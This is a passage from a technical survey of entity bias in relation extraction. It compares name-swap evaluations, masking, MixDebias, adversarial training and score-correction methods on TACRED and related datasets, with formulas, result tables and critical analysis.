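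A further experiment replaced only some of the entities. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced entities rose towards 50%, then partly recovered as the share approached 100%. A text that mixes real and invented entities seems harder than a text with only invented ones. In relation extraction, replacing one name in a pair may therefore affect a model differently from replacing both.

Conflicts between the input and what a model already knows can also matter more as the task gets harder. In *The Table Says Otherwise*, Wang and Liu (2026) changed facts about countries, football clubs and players in database tables. Strong models could often look up a changed fact directly, but they were less reliable when a question required comparing entries or combining tables.

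A model's answer to a factual question about an entity can depend on which name the question uses. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models the same factual questions using different names for the same entity. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. A researcher who tests whether a model has learned a fact should therefore use the name as it appears in the test sentence.

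### An audit that changes only the entity

*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) uses sentences whose correct label does not depend on the entity mentioned. For example, "Financial disclosures revealed that X maintained undisclosed business ties" indicates a conflict of interest whoever X is. A model's prediction should therefore stay the same when the name changes.

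They tested 16 open-weight models with about 1,000 sentence templates for each task, filling in the names of politicians, countries or companies. Each label l has a weight w_l, which is positive for favourable labels. The score of entity e in template t is

s(e, t) = Σ_l w_l · P(l | t, e)

They subtract the average score of all entities in that template and divide by the standard deviation:

δ(e, t) = (s(e, t) − μ_t) / σ_t

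An entity's bias score is the average of δ over templates. Western countries had an average score of 0.277 and Global South countries had an average of −0.053, so the models' predictions depended systematically on the country.

Dividing by σ_t hides the size of the effect. If a name moves a label's probability from 0.990 to 0.991 and other names hardly move it, δ can be large even though no prediction changes. Averaged over many templates, the score mainly measures how consistently a model favours the same entities. The higher bias scores of larger models (0.105 against 0.076) may therefore mean that their preferences are more consistent, not that names change more of their answers.

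None of the tasks is relation extraction, but the principle is easy to apply there. A researcher could put many pairs of names into sentences whose wording alone determines the relation, and report the share of pairs for which the predicted relation changes. The sentences would have to avoid relations that depend on the names, such as alternate_names.

### When the model answers no_relation

A model can score lower after a name swap even if it wasn't relying on memorized facts, since it may have answered no_relation because the new name was unfamiliar or the sentence was unusual.

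Aguda, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Bias in Large Language Models*, report that models often default to no_relation when no listed relation fits, even when a better one, such as shareholder_of, appears in their written reasoning. They tested GPT-4, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on TACRED and REFinD, a dataset of financial reports, and concluded that this "conservative bias" occurs twice as often as hallucination, in which the model invents a relation.

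Their figures for GPT-4 on TACRED show the reverse, with a conservative-bias rate of 8.0% and a hallucination rate of 15.5% at the lower of two randomness settings. The conservative-bias rate is a share of the cases where the model fell back on no_relation (1.2% of examples), while the hallucination rate is a share of all examples. By the paper's formulas, conservative bias affected about 0.1% of all TACRED examples. On REFinD it affected about 0.7%, compared with 0.04% for hallucination, so which error is more common depends on the dataset.

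Aguda and colleagues used only examples whose correct label was no_relation or its equivalent. Their results therefore concern relations missing from the list and don't measure how often models miss a listed relation that the sentence states.

Even so, any tendency to answer no_relation affects the measures of memory. Here are three imaginary models, each tested on 100 conflict sentences:

| Model | New relation | Original relation | no_relation | Memorization ratio |
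|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 20 | 25% |
| B | 30 | 10 | 60 | 25% |
| C | 6 | 0 | 94 | 0% |

Model B has the same ratio as A but extracts half as many relations, and C has the best ratio but extracts almost none. F1 doesn't separate the two kinds of error, since it falls both when a model answers from memory and when it answers no_relation. Reporting all three counts before and after the swap does separate them.

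The prompt also affects these counts. Zhou and colleagues gave text-davinci-003 about 50 questions that the accompanying documents did not answer. With a plain prompt, it correctly chose "I don't know" for 31% of them. This rose to 88% when the prompt included an added instruction and presented the text as the opinion of someone called Bob. The prompt can even change which answer is right. One prompt in *FutureBench* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between knowledge and context, tells models to prefer their own knowledge if the text seems incorrect, so a model that follows its memory may be doing what the user asked.

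### Which measures and models remain

Many companies offer their models only through an interface, so researchers can't see the weights. The earlier measures differ in how much access they need.

| Measure | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Name swaps, Modarressi and colleagues' pairwise consistency, memorization ratio | Answers |
| Hiding the names or the context | Answers |
| Hit@k, TextFooler's word ranking, the 2026 audit's scores | Label probabilities |
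| Attention, gradients, PGD, neighbour mixtures | Weights |
| Splitting test examples by seen and unseen names | Training data |

Some interfaces return probabilities. For those that don't, a researcher can estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times, although this misses small changes. Repeating the question also shows how often the answer changes when the sentence stays the same, which is the baseline for judging the effect of a name swap.

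Hiding the context is less informative for prompted models than for fine-tuned encoders, because a prompted model may reply that there is no text to judge. Testing on unseen entities is rarely possible because developers seldom publish their full pretraining data. Invented names are the nearest substitute, but testing with them doesn't measure how often familiar names cause errors.

Relation extraction tests that change entity names have covered few prompted models, most of them old. Zhou and colleagues tested text-davinci-003 and Llama-2-7B-chat, Wang, Mo and colleagues tested text-davinci-003, and Meng and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. The newest of these models dates from January 2024. Tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-OSS, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 on renamed passages have been limited to question answering, so the size of their entity bias in relation extraction is unknown.

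## Masking, marking and swapping names during training

Researchers have tried most remedies for entity bias on fine-tuned encoders, because they control both the text and the objective used in training. The easiest remedies change only how names appear in the text, by hiding them, adding their types, or swapping them for other names.

### Five ways to write the same sentence

Zhou and Chen fine-tuned three encoders on TACRED with five input formats. The table shows an example of each format and the micro-F1 on the test set. Words in capitals stand for new tokens, whose vectors start out random and change during fine-tuning.

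| Format | Example | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed masks | SUBJECT-PERSON was born in OBJECT-CITY | 69.6 | 70.6 | 60.9 |
| Plain markers | START-1 Bill END-1 was born in START-2 Seattle END-2 | 68.4 | 69.7 | 70.7 |
| Plain markers, punctuation | @ Bill @ was born in # Seattle # | 68.7 | 69.8 | 71.4 |
| Typed markers | START-PERSON Bill END-PERSON was born in START-CITY Seattle END-CITY | 71.5 | 72.9 | 71.0 |
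| Typed markers, punctuation | @ * person * Bill @ was born in # ^ city ^ Seattle # | 70.9 | 72.7 | 74.6 |

Entity types help BERT slightly more than names do. Masks, which give only the type, score about a point higher than plain markers, which give only the name. Typed markers give both and do best, but hiding the names while keeping the types lowers BERT's score by only about two points.

For RoBERTa, masks score 13.7 points below the best typed markers. Zhou and Chen attribute this partly to the new tokens, and writing the typed markers in ordinary punctuation instead does add 3.6 points. But typed markers made of new tokens still score 10 points more than masks, so new tokens seem to do much more harm when they replace a name than when they appear beside it. Either RoBERTa benefits more from names than BERT does, or it performs badly when a token with a random starting vector has to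 convey the type alone. Testing a mask written in ordinary words, such as "@ person @ was born in # city #", would help to decide between these explanations, but it was not among the five formats.

Other teams found the same split between encoders. With masks, RoBERTa-large scored 61.4 for Wang, Mo and colleagues and 62.0 for Mensah and colleagues, who also got 63.6 from LUKE, which starts from RoBERTa's weights. All three scores are below BERT-base's. Masking lowers the scores of RoBERTa and its relatives by 7 to 14 points, but the loss is probably smaller for encoders in general.

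### What masking protects against

The 2023 study of entity replacement by Wang and colleagues includes masked models. ENTRE, its search for damaging names, produced these F1 scores:

| Model | What it receives | TACRED | After ENTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRE | Names and types | 74.6 | 49.3 |
| IRE | Types only | 60.9 | 61.3 |
| LUKE | Names only | 72.7 | 45.0 |
| LUKE | Names and types | 72.3 | 61.2 |
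| LUKE | Types only | 44.9 | 45.9 |

The masked models' scores hold steady because swapping a name for another of the same type leaves a masked sentence unchanged, so no search could find a name that lowers the scores. The small rises probably come from the removal of test examples with wrong entity annotations. The steady scores are therefore not evidence that a masked model uses the context better.

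Masked IRE still ends up 12 points above ordinary IRE, but only after a search of up to 200 rounds. Wang, Mo and colleagues found that RoBERTa did about equally well with and without masks on the ready-made ENTRED file. Mensah and colleagues tested two encoders on three datasets with swapped names, and masking lowered the score in all six cases.

These comparisons all use encoders that handle masks badly. BERT-large with masks scores 70.6 on TACRED, and swapping names for others of the same type could hardly change that score. The masked model would therefore beat IRE by about 21 points after ENTRE's swaps. None of these studies tried an older encoder with masks, although it's an obvious baseline for any remedy tested on swapped names.

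Adding types without hiding the names also raised LUKE's score after the search from 45.0 to 61.2. IRE fell to 49.3 even though it also gets both names and types, and the study doesn't explain the difference.

A masked model is also a useful check on a swapped test set. Its input doesn't include the names, so swapping them should barely change its score. On the biomedical data of Mensah and colleagues, masked LUKE fell from 53.2 to 40.2 and masked RoBERTa from 55.2 to 45.7. Something other than the marked names must have changed, so the ordinary models' losses on that dataset (5.1 and 9.8 points) are poor evidence of entity bias. On TACRED, the masked models lost less than two points.

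### Hiding some of the names in pretraining

Hiding names during pretraining instead leaves them visible for fine-tuning and use. *Matching the Blanks*, introduced earlier, works this way. If f(r) is the vector for the relation in sentence r, the probability that two sentences match, meaning that they are about the same pair of entities, is

P(match) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f(r) · f(r′)))

(Baldini Soares and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, which would reverse its meaning.) In one of their examples, two sentences about Brian Kernighan and the book *Software Tools* match each other, but a third sentence, about Kernighan and Unix, matches neither. Negatives like the third share one entity with the original, so recognizing a single name isn't enough to identify a match.

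The blanks keep the model from simply recognizing both names, but the paper is inconsistent about how often it uses them. One passage defines α as the probability of *keeping* a name, and a later one sets the probability of *replacing* a name to α = 0.7. All four names are visible in only 0.8% of matching pairs if 0.7 is the replacement rate, but in 24% if it is the rate of keeping names. In the second case, the model could often succeed without learning anything about relations.

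Peng and colleagues read it as a replacement rate and used 0.7 in their method, which chooses sentence pairs differently. They link entities in Wikipedia to Wikidata and treat two sentences as a match if Wikidata lists the same relation for both pairs of entities. A sentence about Elon Musk founding SpaceX can match one that calls Bill Gates the co-founder of Microsoft. Training then includes more varied wording for each relation, and entities of the same type in the same role.

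For each matching pair A and B, the model also gets N sentences with other relations. With x standing for a sentence's vector, the loss is

L = −log [ exp(x_A · x_B) / (exp(x_A · x_B) + Σ_i exp(x_A · x_i)) ]

With three negatives whose products are all 0, the loss is log 4, or 1.39, if the match's product is also 0, and 0.34 if the match's product is 2. A second loss term, BERT's original task of predicting hidden words, preserves what the model had already learned. Peng and colleagues left some names visible because a model trained with every name hidden would be unprepared for real names in fine-tuning and could not learn what type of entity a name suggests.

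They then fine-tuned three models on TACRED, using different amounts of training data:

| Training data | Input | BERT | MTB | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Full sentence | 21.1 | 30.4 | 48.5 |
| 1% | Only context | 16.7 | 23.1 | 39.3 |
| 1% | Only mentions | 22.0 | 30.8 | 35.0 |
| 100% | Full sentence | 68.3 | 69.1 | 69.5 |
| 100% | Only context | 57.0 | 58.1 | 59.3 |
| 100% | Only mentions | 46.6 | 43.3 | 45.0 |

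The gain on full sentences shrinks as the training data grows, from 27 points with 703 examples to 5.4 with a tenth of the data and 1.2 with all of it. Baldini Soares and colleagues found the same pattern, with a gain on the development set of 10.6 points with 1% of the data and 0.5 with all of it. This kind of pretraining looks well worth using when the training dataset is small and specialised.

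Its effect on entity bias is less certain. With all the data, the context-only score rose by 2.3 points and the mention-only score fell by 1.6. Both changes are in the right direction, but scores from partial inputs don't show what a model uses in a full sentence. The gains may also come more from Wikidata than from the blanks, since the comparison doesn't include a model pretrained with every name visible.

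The matching rule could even teach the model some entity bias. It treats each sentence as expressing whatever relation Wikidata lists for the pair, though Peng and colleagues acknowledge that many sentences don't. At a masking rate of 0.7, both names are visible in 9% of sentences, and there the model can reduce its loss by recalling a fact about the pair.

### Swapping names, with and without a penalty

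Plain name swapping in the training set has given mixed results, even though it should make names useless as a cue. Wang, Mo and colleagues found that it raised RoBERTa's score on ENTRED by 3.5 points but lowered its score on TACRED by 4.5. Mensah and colleagues tested it with two encoders on the original and swapped test sets of three datasets, and it lowered the score in all 12 cases, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

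MixDebias, which He and colleagues proposed together with their DREB benchmark, keeps the original sentence and adds a swapped copy. For each training sentence, it draws new names of the same types from a list of names in the training set. The model reads both versions and produces two probability distributions over the relations, P for the original and P′ for the copy. The training objective then penalises the difference between them:

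L_swap = ½ [KL(P ‖ P′) + KL(P′ ‖ P)], where KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_r P(r) log (P(r) / Q(r))

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are the same. It isn't symmetric, so the method averages both directions. If a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to city_of_birth and 0.1 to no_relation for "Bill was born in Seattle", but 0.5 to each for "Maria was born in Chicago", the two divergences are 0.37 and 0.51, and the penalty is 0.44.

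MixDebias uses the label only when training on the original sentence, and trains the model to make the same prediction for the copy. It avoids the drop in performance that plain swapping causes on ordinary test sets, possibly because the model still learns from names in the sentences where they belong.

### Giving less weight to what the names give away

The other half of MixDebias changes how much each training example counts. Two older methods do this with a second model that takes only the names as input. Let b(r) be the probability that this names-only model gives to relation r.

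A *product of experts* multiplies the two models' probabilities during training and rescales them to add up to one:

P_train(r) = P(r) · b(r) / Σ P(r′) · b(r′)

Suppose there are two possible relations and the main model gives each a probability of 0.5. If the names-only model gives the correct relation 0.9, the normalized product is also 0.9, so the loss is small and the main model learns little from the example. If the names are misleading and the names-only model gives the correct relation only 0.1, the loss is about 20 times as large. At test time, the main model makes predictions without the names-only model.

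*Debiased focal loss* multiplies the ordinary loss by a weight instead. With c as the correct relation and γ as a setting that controls the strength of the effect,

L = −(1 − b(c))^γ · log P(c)

Both methods therefore concentrate training on examples that the names alone wouldn't solve.

MixDebias has no separate names-only model. It runs the main model on the context alone and estimates the bias by subtraction:

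bias = P(c) − λ · P_context(c)

L_weight = −(1 − bias) · log P(c)

He and colleagues got the best results with λ = 0.2. If P(c) is 0.9 and the probability from the context alone is 0.2, the estimated bias is 0.86 and the weight is 0.14. If the probability from the context alone is also 0.9, the weight is 0.28, so the example counts twice as much. With λ = 0 the formula becomes ordinary focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that are already easy for the model. The context-only estimate could be unreliable if the model hasn't learned to read sentences without names.

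The total loss is L_weight + β · L_swap. The F1 scores are for TACRED and DREB's swapped version of it. R-Drop is a general method that runs the same sentence through the network twice, with different random parts switched off each time, and penalises any difference between the predictions.

| Training method | LUKE, TACRED | LUKE, DREB | IRE, TACRED | IRE, DREB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.82 | 44.40 | 71.27 | 50.94 |
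| Focal loss | 69.94 | 45.55 | 71.11 | 50.97 |
| R-Drop | 70.99 | 46.68 | 71.13 | 52.98 |
| Debiased focal loss | 65.04 | 48.48 | 65.72 | 56.28 |
| Product of experts | 63.32 | 47.63 | 64.72 | 54.67 |
| MixDebias | 69.93 | 62.44 | 71.99 | 70.02 |
| MixDebias without swaps | 69.68 | 45.77 | 71.33 | 52.60 |
| MixDebias without weighting | 69.66 | 62.06 | 71.92 | 70.21 |

The product of experts and debiased focal loss lose more on TACRED (6 to 8 points) than they gain on DREB (3 to 5 points). One likely reason is the large no_relation class. When the names suggest no particular relation, a names-only model will usually answer no_relation, so both methods give little weight to most examples with that label. A model trained this way would probably predict relations too often. Precision and recall would show whether it does, but He and colleagues report only F1.

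MixDebias adds 18 to 19 points on DREB and changes the TACRED score by less than one. Nearly all of the gain comes from the swaps. Removing them lowers LUKE's score by 16.67 points and IRE's by 17.42, whereas removing the weighting lowers LUKE's by 0.38 and raises IRE's by 0.19. Across both models and all three datasets, removing the weighting never lowered the DREB score by as much as a point. There seems to be little reason to keep it, although He et al. call the two parts complementary in most scenarios.

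The small gain from R-Drop suggests that consistent predictions are not enough by themselves and that the new names matter. It's unclear how much the penalty adds to plain swapping, because He and colleagues didn't test swapping alone.

### Training on the test's own kind of change

MixDebias trains a model to give the same answer when a name is swapped for another of the same type, and DREB tests whether it does. MixDebias takes the new names from the training set, while DREB takes them from Wikidata. The model has therefore learned something that carries over to names it never saw in training, but this isn't evidence that it has become better at reading sentences.

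Masked BERT-large receives no names as input, so it should score about 70.6 on both TACRED and DREB's version of it, provided that the swaps preserve entity types. IRE with MixDebias scores 71.99 and 70.02, which means a fairly elaborate training method roughly matches a 2018 encoder with names masked. MixDebias may help more where names carry real information, as in the earlier tests on unseen entities, but no one seems to have tested this.

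Same-type swaps can't reveal a shortcut based on entity types, so the penalty can't discourage one. It might even encourage such shortcuts, since type is the only cue from the mentions that stays the same in every swap. IRE, whose input includes the types, gets the higher DREB score. This is consistent with the model relying on a type shortcut, but it could equally come from using types properly.

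The penalty also encourages the model to keep the original answer when a swap has made it wrong, as can happen with pronouns. If DREB contains the same mistakes, repeating them raises the model's score. Separate scores for pairs with and without pronouns would show how much this matters, especially on Re-TACRED, where MixDebias raises LUKE's score from 39.40 to 77.71.

He and colleagues also tested the models on the names alone. Ordinary models were often nearly certain of a relation, while models trained with MixDebias were much less certain. This suggests that the MixDebias models associate names with relations less strongly, though they may still use names just as much when given full sentences.

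### Keeping the names and changing the context

The opposite approach keeps the names and edits the context until the relation changes. The model then trains on the same pair of entities with two different labels, so it can't predict both correctly from the entities' names or types alone. This seems more effective than swapping names, but it is harder to automate.

Zhang, Qian and Zhang (2022), in *Automatically Generating Counterfactuals for Relation Classification*, do it by borrowing words from other training sentences. Their method has four steps:

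1. It picks a training sentence with a different label.
2. It draws a graph of the grammatical links between the words in each sentence and looks for two entities in similar positions.
3. It replaces a word next to the original entity with a word of the same part of speech from the borrowed sentence. A second version replaces the words that connect the two entities.
4. It gives the new sentence the borrowed sentence's label, and keeps it if a trained classifier no longer predicts the original relation.

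For example, "They drank wine produced by wineries" becomes "They drank wine bought from wineries", and the label changes from product-producer to entity-origin.

The last step is weak because the classifier that checks the sentences may itself rely on shortcuts. In one of the paper's examples, replacing "caused by" with "produced by" in a sentence about wounds from scourging changes the label from cause and effect to product and producer, although the meaning is almost the same. Training on such pairs may teach a model to match single words, which is the same weakness that the word-substitution attacks exposed.

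The extra sentences raised the F1 of a BERT classifier from 69.9 to 70.4 on TACRED and from 88.6 to 89.0 on SemEval-2010 Task 8. Two older models gained between 0.7 and 1.5 points.

Zhang and colleagues also trained on news from the ACE 2005 dataset and tested on other kinds of text, a change unrelated to swapping names.

| Test text | BERT classifier, before | BERT classifier, after | Older LSTM, before | Older LSTM, after |
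|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast conversation | 68.5 | 69.0 | 48.5 | 52.6 |
| Telephone conversation | 69.4 | 70.4 | 42.5 | 46.2 |
| Weblogs | 59.5 | 60.2 | 38.8 | 41.1 |

The BERT classifier gained at most one point. Unlike MixDebias, though, the method was tested on a kind of change not used in its training. The experiments don't include swapped names, so they don't show whether the method reduces entity bias.

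The partly masked pretraining of Peng and colleagues also improved results on a test of this sort. On FewRel's biomedical sentences, it raised BERT's accuracy with one example of each relation from 74.6% to 79.7%. Accuracy rose from 68.3% to 74.5% from the context alone, but only from 31.6% to 33.5% from the mentions alone, so the gain probably comes from better use of context. With five examples of each relation, the *Matching the Blanks* model was more accurate than theirs, at 87.9% against 84.9%.

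Rosenman and colleagues changed only which pair of entities was marked, leaving the names and context as they were. They added half of their challenge set to TACRED's training data, enlarging it by 8%, and tested on the other half. Accuracy rose greatly on pairs without the relation and fell slightly on pairs with it. It was still far from perfect, even though the training and test examples came from the same source. On TACRED's own test set, three of the four models improved slightly and RoBERTa's score fell by about half a point.

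That challenge set would be a good test for MixDebias, because a model that had only shifted its reliance from names to types would still fail on it. The sentences in which Taillé and colleagues swapped the killer and the victim would be another good test, because they keep the familiar names but reverse who killed whom.

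## Adversarial training, information limits and correction at test time

Masking and swapping change the words in a model's input. Researchers can also leave the words unchanged and, during training, perturb the vectors that represent names or add noise to those vectors. A third option is to train the model as usual and correct its scores afterwards.

### Training on the worst small change

READ is the name of a training method as well as of the attack study described earlier. Li, Hogan and Shang first tried training on sentences that an attack had altered. This raised FineCL's F1 on SemEval-2010 Task 8 from 50.8 to 53.1 with 1% of the training data, but lowered it on Re-TACRED from 83.2 to 82.7 with 10% of the data. Searching for replacement words is also slow, so they perturbed word vectors instead, much as the PGD attack does. The training objective is

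min_θ E [ max_(‖δ‖ ≤ ε) L(f_θ(X + δ), y) ]

Here X holds the word vectors of a sentence, y is the correct relation, θ stands for the model's weights, and E is the average over training examples. The inner part is PGD's search for the perturbation δ, of length at most ε, that raises the loss L the most. This search takes one to three steps per sentence. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that worst-case loss. For "Bill was born in Seattle", the search might shift the vector of "Seattle" in the direction that most lowers the score of city_of_birth, and training then teaches the model to predict city_of_birth anyway.

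READ adds a second perturbation for each word and stores it in a table covering the whole vocabulary, so it carries over from one sentence to the next. When a word appears, the search starts from the stored value and saves the new one afterwards. An earlier method, TA-VAT, uses a single table, while READ uses one for entity words and one for context words. "Washington" as a marked entity and "Washington" elsewhere in a sentence therefore have separate entries.

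READ also leaves a random 10% of context words unperturbed on SemEval, and 15% on Re-TACRED and Wiki80. Li, Hogan and Shang do this to leave more of the perturbation for the names, since the limit ε applies to the whole sentence, and to give the model more chances to learn from intact context.

The first effect is probably small. Suppose a sentence has 30 words, three of them entity words, and the perturbation is spread evenly. Leaving four of the 27 context words unperturbed makes the perturbation of each entity word about 7% longer, but it does the same for the other 23 context words, so most of the freed perturbation goes to them.

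The table gives FineCL's accuracy under attack, in percent.

| Dataset | Training | PGD | TextBugger | BAE | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval | Ordinary | 42.2 | 39.2 | 30.5 | 15.9 |
| SemEval | TA-VAT | 45.2 | 41.6 | 31.6 | 16.5 |
| SemEval | READ | 51.5 | 42.6 | 32.5 | 18.8 |
| Re-TACRED | Ordinary | 56.4 | 31.7 | 41.4 | 27.6 |
| Re-TACRED | TA-VAT | 68.6 | 28.9 | 41.8 | 30.0 |
| Re-TACRED | READ | 76.2 | 34.0 | 49.6 | 38.9 |
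| Wiki80 | Ordinary | 58.7 | 26.3 | 37.8 | 8.5 |
| Wiki80 | TA-VAT | 74.0 | 29.2 | 39.3 | 8.3 |
| Wiki80 | READ | 76.3 | 28.8 | 40.0 | 10.7 |

READ helps most against PGD, which perturbs vectors much as READ's training does. Against attacks that change words, it gains only 2 to 3.5 points on SemEval and Wiki80. The SemEval gain under TextFooler may be even smaller, because there are two published figures for the ordinary model, and READ's 18.8% is only 0.7 points above the higher one, 18.1%.

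The rise on Re-TACRED, from 27.6% to 38.9%, is much larger. Part of it could come from no_relation examples, which make up 63% of the dataset, if READ makes the model's no_relation predictions harder for attacks to change. F1 on unaltered sentences also rose, from 87.1 to 88.7, so the model hadn't simply stopped predicting relations. Separate results for examples with and without a relation would show where robustness improved.

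Li, Hogan and Shang also tested the two new components separately, but only on SemEval. Without either, READ is the same as TA-VAT and scores 16.5% under TextFooler. Adding only the separate tables gives 16.3%, and adding only the clean words gives 18.8%, the same as the full method. The clean words therefore account for the whole gain over TA-VAT. But that gain is 23 examples in 1,000, and it's unclear whether the clean words matter as much on Re-TACRED.

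On unaltered sentences, READ helps most when data is scarce. With 1% of the training set, it raises F1 from 50.8 to 53.2 on SemEval and from 62.8 to 64.4 on Re-TACRED. TA-VAT achieves 1.7 of the 2.4 points on SemEval and 1.3 of the 1.6 on Re-TACRED, so most of the benefit comes from adversarial training in general. Adding training sentences written by ChatGPT works about as well as READ on SemEval but lowers accuracy on Wiki80.

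### Whether the model relies less on names

Li, Hogan and Shang conclude that READ "successfully reduces the model's reliance on entities", based on a second round of attacks, again on FineCL, using Wiki80. FreeLB in the table is an adversarial training method that stores no perturbations.

| Attack | Training | Entity Ratio | Entity Freq | Attack success, entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Ordinary | 36.4 | 90.7 | 84.2 |
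| TextFooler | FreeLB | 36.7 | 89.0 | 85.2 |
| TextFooler | TA-VAT | 36.5 | 89.7 | 86.9 |
| TextFooler | READ | 35.4 | 89.7 | 80.0 |
| BAE | Ordinary | 51.1 | 89.0 | 38.2 |
| BAE | FreeLB | 53.2 | 91.0 | 36.1 |
| BAE | TA-VAT | 51.4 | 89.0 | 36.7 |
| BAE | READ | 50.4 | 87.7 | 34.5 |

With READ, Entity Freq and Entity Ratio each fall by one point under TextFooler. For Entity Freq, that is about ten examples in 1,000, which could easily be chance, and FreeLB has a lower Entity Freq than READ. Entity words make up 17.4% of the text, so even after READ their share of the changed words is twice their share of the text. If these measures are evidence that the original model relied too much on names, they are almost equally strong evidence that the model still does after READ.

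Attack success on entities fell more clearly, by 4.2 points. However, TextFooler also became less successful overall, changing 88.9% of READ's correct predictions compared with 91.2% of the ordinary model's. Because the entity figure probably counts changed words rather than examples, a few more failed attacks could lower it even if the model used names as before. The paper doesn't give attack success on context words after training. If that fell by a similar amount, READ made the model more robust in general rather than less dependent on names.

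The limit ε on the shift in the vectors was also small, between 0.2 and 0.6 for the entire sentence. That is probably less than the distance between the vectors of "Seattle" and "Chicago", so a model could ignore every shift of that size and still associate each city with a different relation. Tests on swapped names, such as ENTRED or DREB, would detect this, but Li, Hogan and Shang didn't run any.

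### Adding noise to names

Mensah and colleagues try to limit directly how much of a name's identity reaches the classifier. Their method is a variational information bottleneck, which passes a vector through noise and makes the model pay a penalty for the information that survives. For each entity word with input vector x, two small networks compute a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The method then draws a noisy vector z and mixes it with the original:

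z = μ + σ · u, where u is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1

x′ = (1 − β) · x + β · z

The encoder receives x′ for entity words and the unchanged vectors for context words. The best setting in their experiments was β = 0.5. The training loss is

L = L_CE + α · KL(N(μ, σ²) ‖ N(0, 1))

L_CE is the ordinary classification loss, and N(μ, σ²) is the normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². For one number in the vector, the KL term equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). It is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, because z is then random noise from the same distribution for every name. When μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, it is 3.8, because z stays close to a value that can identify the name. In principle, the model should keep only information that improves classification enough to outweigh the penalty, such as whether the name belongs to a company or a person.

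With β at 0.5, though, half of the original vector bypasses the bottleneck. The noise in z partly obscures it, so the method makes the name harder to identify but doesn't strictly limit how much information about it gets through.

Mensah and colleagues' derivation is also flawed, because it treats the penalty as a bound on I(X; Z | E), the information Z gives about the text when the entity is already known. Making that quantity small wouldn't stop Z from revealing the entity. The penalty is better than this derivation suggests, since it compares z with the same distribution for every name and so limits everything z can reveal about the name's vector.

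The weight α is also hard to interpret. The paper sets it to a ratio between the two losses so that they contribute equally. If α is L_CE divided by the KL term, the weighted KL term always equals L_CE, and the penalty affects training only if the software treats α as a constant when computing gradients, which the paper doesn't specify.

The method was tested on news and web text (TACRED), financial reports (REFinD) and biomedical abstracts (BioRED). Each cell in the table gives micro-F1 on the original test set, then on a version with swapped names. Neighbour mixtures, the method of Wang, Mo and colleagues, blend each name's vector with those of similar words.

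| Model | Training | TACRED | REFinD | BioRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUKE | Ordinary | 71.1 / 63.8 | 75.0 / 73.4 | 56.9 / 51.8 |
| LUKE | Neighbour mixtures | 68.6 / 64.8 | 74.5 / 73.8 | 58.3 / 53.4 |
| LUKE | Bottleneck | 70.4 / 66.5 | 75.4 / 74.8 | 61.2 / 58.7 |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 70.8 / 61.5 | 75.1 / 72.7 | 57.7 / 47.9 |
| RoBERTa | Neighbour mixtures | 70.5 / 67.5 | 74.9 / 73.7 | 57.3 / 52.5 |
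| RoBERTa | Bottleneck | 70.7 / 67.2 | 75.4 / 74.4 | 63.0 / 52.5 |

On TACRED with swapped names, the bottleneck adds 2.7 points for LUKE and 5.7 for RoBERTa, and it lowers the score on the original test set by less than one point. For RoBERTa, however, neighbour mixtures do equally well. On financial reports, where swapping names had lowered scores only slightly, the gains are below two points.

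The improvements are largest on BioRED, but they are poor evidence of less entity bias because scores on the original test set also rise, by 4.3 and 5.3 points. RoBERTa's gap between the original and swapped test sets widens slightly, from 9.8 to 10.5 points. The noise may merely reduce overfitting. Masked models also lost many points on the swapped version, so something besides the marked names probably differs between the two versions.

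### What the variance measures

Mensah and colleagues argue that their method also shows when a model relies on names, because the variance σ² is low when the model relies on the entity and high when it relies on the context.

This interpretation is doubtful because the small networks compute σ from a word's input vector, before the encoder has processed the sentence. The same name therefore gets essentially the same variance in every sentence, whether or not the context determines the relation.

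On REFinD, the variance seems to reflect entity type. The examples with the highest variance mostly give the date a company was formed. After the name swap, the share of examples in LUKE's lowest-variance group rose from 4.6% to 13.2%. If low variance meant reliance on names, this rise would mean that LUKE relied more on names after the swap, even though the swap had replaced the familiar ones.

One of the bottleneck's errors shows how hard it is to separate useful information from bias. In a company's financial filing, the swap had replaced the names of an officer and the company with "Gerhard Launer" and "the Roosevelt Institute". The model predicted that Launer worked for a university, but the label was employment by an organization, which is a separate relation in REFinD. "Institute" is a reasonable hint about the employer's type, and little in the context contradicted it.

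### Subtracting what the names suggest

Wang and colleagues (2022) leave training alone and correct the scores afterwards, so their method, CoRE, also works on models that somebody has already trained. The final scores start from Y(x), the normal prediction for the full sentence:

Y_final = Y(x) − λ₁ · Y(x̄, e) − λ₂ · Y(x̄)

Y(x̄, e) is the entity-only prediction described earlier, and Y(x̄) is the prediction with no input. Wang and colleagues try values of λ₁ and λ₂ between −2 and 2, in steps of 0.1, and keep the pair that scores best on the validation set. They use the same two weights for every test sentence. If the entity types are known, CoRE also rules out relations that don't fit them.

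For the sentence about Alan Gross in a Cuban military hospital, IRE predicted origin instead of the correct relation, country of residence. CoRE corrected this error. The scores below are invented, with λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 0.2, to show how such a correction works.

| Relation | Full sentence | Names only | No input | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| origin | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 − 1.0 − 0.0 = 1.50 |
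| country of residence | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 − 0.25 − 0.0 = 1.75 |
| no_relation | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 − 0.5 − 0.4 = −0.90 |

The model first scores origin half a point above country of residence. The names are strongly associated with origin, so the subtraction lowers origin's score more. Country of residence then scores higher whenever λ₁ is above one third.

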